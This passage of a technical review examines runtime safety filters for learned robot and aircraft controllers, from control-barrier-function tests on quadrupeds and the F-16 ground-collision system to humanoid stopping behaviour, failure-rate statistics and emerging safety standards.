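| Filtered training, distance-based CBF | 8.0% | 31.0% | 51.6% | 66.2% |
| SAFTER | 0.3% | 1.2% | 11.4% | 38.6% |

Checking the braking manoeuvre clearly helped, but SAFTER still failed in more than a third of the runs in the hardest layout. Its proof covers a simplified robot that moves smoothly across a plane. The filter's model leaves out the robot's legs, so it cannot predict a fall. The controller also updates its commands only ten times per second.

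Cinun and Hu trained four versions of a policy with different learning signals. With the same filter in operation, their failure rates in the hardest layout ranged from 20.6% to 98.0%. The training updates for the worst versions did not account for how the filter changes the effect of a proposed action. Penalising the filter's corrections, a common way to reduce a policy's dependence on the filter, raised SAFTER's failure rate from 20.6% to 38.6%. A filter that seems adequate with one policy may therefore be inadequate with another.

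A real Go2 robot using SAFTER reached the goal in 73.3% of 30 runs on one map and 76.7% of 30 runs on another. With CBF-RL, it reached the goal in 63.3% of runs on the first map and 0% on the second.

A robot's learned model may wrongly predict a safe outcome, as the world model in the earlier car simulation did when it predicted a jump to safety. The predicted state looked familiar, so it did not reveal the error. Seo and colleagues therefore check whether several networks agree about the transition to that state. Their filter and the one from Eisele and colleagues both rely on the networks disagreeing when they are wrong, but networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

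### Failures that the policy and filter share

The most dangerous faults affect the policy and the filter at the same time. Safety engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. In the Go2 trials with the drifting position estimate, the controller steered the robot into an obstacle and the standard CBF allowed it. Both used the same wrong position, so making the filter's calculation more precise would not have helped.

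Additional measurements help only if they fail independently. Each delivery drone receives position reports from its neighbours, but all the reports depend on satellite signals, so interference in one area can corrupt the drone's own position estimate and its neighbours' reports at the same time. The heading comes from different sensors, which is why Zongo and Wei could treat it as reliable.

A policy and a filter can also share an incomplete list of hazards, which even perfect sensors and training would not correct. In both drone studies, the reward penalises closeness to other drones, and the action filter checks the same distance. If a construction crane blocks a route, the reward does not penalise flying towards it, and no condition in the filter forbids it. The filter for electrical switching has a similar limitation. The researchers mark the cabinets, handles and nearby walls in a camera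 image before the arm moves, so the filter has no constraint for a loose cable they did not mark.

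## Deployed systems and safety certification

The clearest field record of a runtime filter comes from a fighter jet flown by a human pilot. Learned controllers have much less operating experience with runtime filters, most of it on test ranges or behind physical barriers.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) stops pilots from flying undamaged F-16s into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot fatalities. The system compares the aircraft's path with a digital terrain map. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It is conventional software that supervises a human pilot rather than a learned controller.

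*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student F-16 pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9g over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over at about the moment of the instructor's third radio call to recover, and levelled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average speed of the dive, the aircraft would have fallen that distance in about three seconds.

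Lockheed Martin credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and states that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The saves show that the filter works in real emergencies, but calculating its failure rate would also require the number of crashes it failed to prevent and the number of times it pulled up needlessly.

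The designers of Auto GCAS treated needless activations as a serious problem. Air Combat Command, which operates most of the US Air Force's fighters, states that the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions". Auto GCAS is therefore a very permissive filter that has to act late. An F-16 in a 60° dive at 400 knots loses about 510 m of height during a 5g pull-up at constant speed, and another 180 m for every second the pull-up is delayed. A system that acted five seconds earlier than necessary would take control at about 1,400 m, where the pilot may be diving on purpose. Pilots can override Auto GCAS, so frequent false alarms could also teach them to ignore it.

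### Learned agents in the X-62A

In 2020, a learned agent beat an expert human pilot in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that DARPA's developers later loaded an agent onto the X-62A, where it flew several sorties against simulated adversaries. The X-62A, also called VISTA, is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test experimental flight controllers.

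The main safeguard before take-off was gradual testing. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how teams test an agent in a software simulation, then in a simulation that includes the aircraft's hardware, and only then in flight. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the safety of a planned flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft in formation with another. During the flight, a runtime filter prevents collisions, and a safety pilot watches, ready to take control at any time. The aircraft keep enough distance for the pilot to recover from a mistake. A successful flight under such conditions is evidence that the whole arrangement works, but only weak evidence of how the network would perform alone.

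*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) describes flight tests of Guardrails, a CBF-based filter, on the X-62A. The filter simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, and calculates how close that manoeuvre would come to breaking a limit. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches the limit. For example, if the pilot commands the nose down at 4° per second, the backup commands it up at 8° per second, and the backup has a quarter of the weight, the nose drops at 1° per second.

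Guardrails kept the aircraft within its limits on acceleration, altitude and position in all 14 tests, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 19% per test. The guardrails again supervised a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a CBF filter to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

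### How industrial robots keep their distance

Most industrial arms follow programmed motions, so the supervised controller is not learned. The simplest safeguard is a *protective stop*, which halts the arm when a sensor detects a person in a forbidden zone. *Speed and separation monitoring* lets the arm keep working while someone is nearby, as long as it could still stop before they touched. A simplified version of the minimum distance is

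S = v_h(t + v/a) + vt + v²/(2a) + m,

where v_h is the person's walking speed, v is the robot's speed towards the person, t is the system's reaction time, a is the braking deceleration and m is a margin for measurement errors. The first term is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped. The next two are how far the robot moves while reacting and braking.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 s, the robot brakes at 2 m/s² and the margin is 0.1 m. At 1 m/s, the robot then needs 1.41 m of separation from the person. At 0.25 m/s it needs 0.50 m, and it must be stationary once the person is 0.26 m away.

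The calculation uses only speeds and distances, so it works just as well for a learned policy. Römer and colleagues applied a similar rule to a learned policy in their path-consistent filter. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* explains that wheeled warehouse robots also stop when a person comes too close.

### When stopping is not safe

Unlike a robot arm bolted to the floor, which can always stop, an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. A humanoid that loses power collapses and may injure people nearby, including the person who pressed the emergency button.

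The American company Agility Robotics found that a safeguard can create a new hazard in its humanoid robot, Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* reports that the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell whenever communication with that controller failed.

Agility responded by moving the safety controller onto the robot and adding a *category 1 stop*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that this stop keeps the motors powered until Digit comes to rest, then cuts the power.

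The general solution is to choose a fallback that ends in a state the machine can hold. A humanoid could sit or kneel, for example. An aircraft can hold level flight only until its fuel runs out, so somebody has to take over eventually. In the Arizona case, the student pilot regained consciousness during the recovery.

With this solution, whatever balances the robot while it sits down becomes part of the safety system. If a learned policy does the balancing, the emergency stop depends on the component it should guard against. A separate, simpler controller would avoid this dependence, but it would have to work from any posture, including halfway through a step while carrying a heavy box.

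No fallback helps if the battery or a leg joint fails, so people also need to stay out of the area where the robot could fall. The formula above doesn't account for this area because it assumes that the robot stays where it stops. A falling humanoid 1.7 m tall can hit someone 1.7 m away, or further if its arms are stretched out.

### What Digit 5 does when a person approaches

Agility announced its new robot, Digit 5, in September 2026 in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. The robot continuously watches for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to the announcement as quoted in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. Agility's chief technology officer said the response depends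 on the kind of human presence the robot detects. The robot also gives visible and audible signals before it moves.

Agility calls this *cooperative safety*, meaning that robots and people share a space without barriers but at a safe distance. The term does not cover physical contact.

Digit's movements are at least partly learned. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes how Agility developed the robot's whole-body controller with NVIDIA's simulation tools. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the company's robots did not rely entirely on AI, because a machine that heavy must not act on a wrong answer. In Digit 5, however, AI also detects the people the robot has to avoid, so the safety check, like the controller, relies on learned components.

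Agility's operating experience provides little evidence of how safely its robots will work alongside people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, but earlier Digits had to work behind barriers. It also notes that legged humanoids are less predictable and pose a bigger risk to people nearby than similar wheeled robots. Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026) reports that Digit 5 will ship in 2027. Agility is adding a handheld stop device from FORT Robotics so that a supervisor can halt a robot whose own sensors have missed something.

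### What NVIDIA's Halos provides

To detect people, Digit 5 uses Halos for Robotics, a set of hardware and software that NVIDIA launched in June 2026. The Halos computer, IGX Thor, has a small processor for safety functions with its own power supply and clock, so a crash in the main AI software should not disable that processor. Halos also includes an operating system and example designs that robot makers can adapt, but it is not a finished safety filter.

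One of these designs uses cameras mounted around the building instead of on the robot:

1. A neural network finds people and vehicles in the images and tracks them.
2. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data.
3. Another component combines the views and discards reports that arrive too late.
4. A simple program on the isolated processor decides whether to stop the robot, change its speed or switch off some of its onboard safety functions.

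The last option is useful when an autonomous forklift works inside a lorry trailer, where it may treat the walls as obstacles and slow to a crawl. If the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the program mutes the forklift's own safety system so that the forklift can work at normal speed. The program switches the system back on when a worker enters or the monitor detects poor camera conditions.

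While the onboard system is muted, safety depends on a neural network detecting every person. The monitor flags unfamiliar images, but the network can also be wrong in ordinary situations, as can Seo and colleagues' latent filters. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept for this forklift, but that inspection does not establish a record of safe operation.

NVIDIA also runs an accredited laboratory that inspects how customers use Halos. The final certificate has to come from an outside body, such as TÜV Rheinland. Agility is using the laboratory to prepare for certification.

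### Why testing alone is weak evidence

If a robot fails at a constant rate of r times per hour, the probability that it gets through n hours without a failure is e^(−rn). This probability is 5% when rn = ln 20, or about 3. After n hours without a failure, the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is therefore

r = 3/n.

To show that a robot fails less than once in a million hours, engineers would need three million hours without a failure. Hobbs and colleagues report that in commercial aviation, the most serious failures must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

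| Rate to be shown | Hours needed without a failure | One robot running continuously | 500 robots, 16 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 4 days |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 375 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 1,027 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the fleet would need another seven months to reach one in a million. The calculation is also valid only if the robot and its surroundings stay the same. Strictly speaking, retraining the policy makes it a new robot, so earlier test hours no longer count.

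Even if Digit's 65,000 hours had included no dangerous failures, the true rate could be as high as one per 22,000 hours or so. Almost none of those hours are relevant to work without barriers.

Digit's onboard safety controller meets *performance level d*, according to Automation World. In ISO 13849, the standard that defines these levels, level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers calculate this rate for certified safety hardware from the known failure rates of its components and from how many faults it can detect in itself. They have no such data for calculating how likely a neural network is to overlook a person crouching behind a pallet.

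### Certifying the monitor instead of the policy

*Runtime assurance*, the aerospace term for a safety filter, reduces how much engineers have to prove. They verify a small monitor and a fallback controller, which limit what a complex controller can do. Hobbs and colleagues argue that this offers a near-term path to certification for autonomous systems. If a robot relied on its policy alone, engineers would have to recertify it after each retraining.

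A separate monitor also reduces the operating time needed for testing. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous action gets through once in a million hours. Engineers can support the first figure with 3,000 hours of operation without a dangerous proposal. For the second, they can feed the monitor 3,000 dangerous proposals on a test bench and check that it catches them all. Together, the two tests support the one-in-a-million figure with at least 90% confidence, without three million hours of operation.

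The calculation fails if the policy and the monitor make the same mistakes, as happened in the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues when the filter shared the planner's latent state. The calculation also requires the staged proposals to resemble those the policy actually makes.

Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system and not replace all confidence in its main controller.

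### Standards and law

Official requirements for learned safety functions are still incomplete:

| Document | Status | Bearing on learned components |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 (aircraft) | First published in 2017, revised in 2021 | Describes how to use runtime assurance to limit functions that are too complex to verify conventionally |
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 (industrial robots) | Published in February 2025 | Sets requirements for each safety function |
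| ISO 25785-1 (balancing industrial robots) | Committee draft in mid-2026 | Its scope does not mention machine learning |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (AI in functional safety) | In development | Deals directly with AI in safety functions |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027 | Has a high-risk category for AI safety functions |

The ASTM approach suits a learned policy under a conventional monitor, but it is less helpful when the monitor itself is learned, because the monitor is the part engineers are supposed to be able to verify.

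AIplusInfo's *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards* reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 organises its requirements by safety function and now includes robots that work alongside people. The requirements therefore concern functions such as the protective stop, regardless of which program moves the arm. A neural network that triggers the stop would have to be as reliable as the conventional sensor it replaces, and that reliability is hard to show for the reasons above.

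ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around. According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, published by BSI, the British standards body, the existing standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots and the one for service robots does not apply to factories. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines its subject as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, which would mean publication around mid-2028, a year after Digit 5 is due to ship.

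ISO/IEC TS 22440 may matter more for human detection in robots like Digit 5. Agility, which contributes to the specification, wants developers to measure how often an AI safety function fails, identify the causes and keep monitoring it after deployment. One reason it gives for monitoring is *model drift*, in which a network becomes less accurate as conditions change.

Unlike the voluntary standards, the EU regulation is legally binding. Its high-risk category covers safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning, which manufacturers must have assessed by an outside body. Lawyers can still dispute whether this includes a network that stops learning before it is sold. Either way, the category applies to the component that performs the safety function, so a warehouse robot with a learned policy would probably fall outside it if a conventional laser scanner triggers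 its stops. If the maker replaced the scanner with a neural network that recognises people, the robot could need the outside assessment, even if the change reduced accidents.
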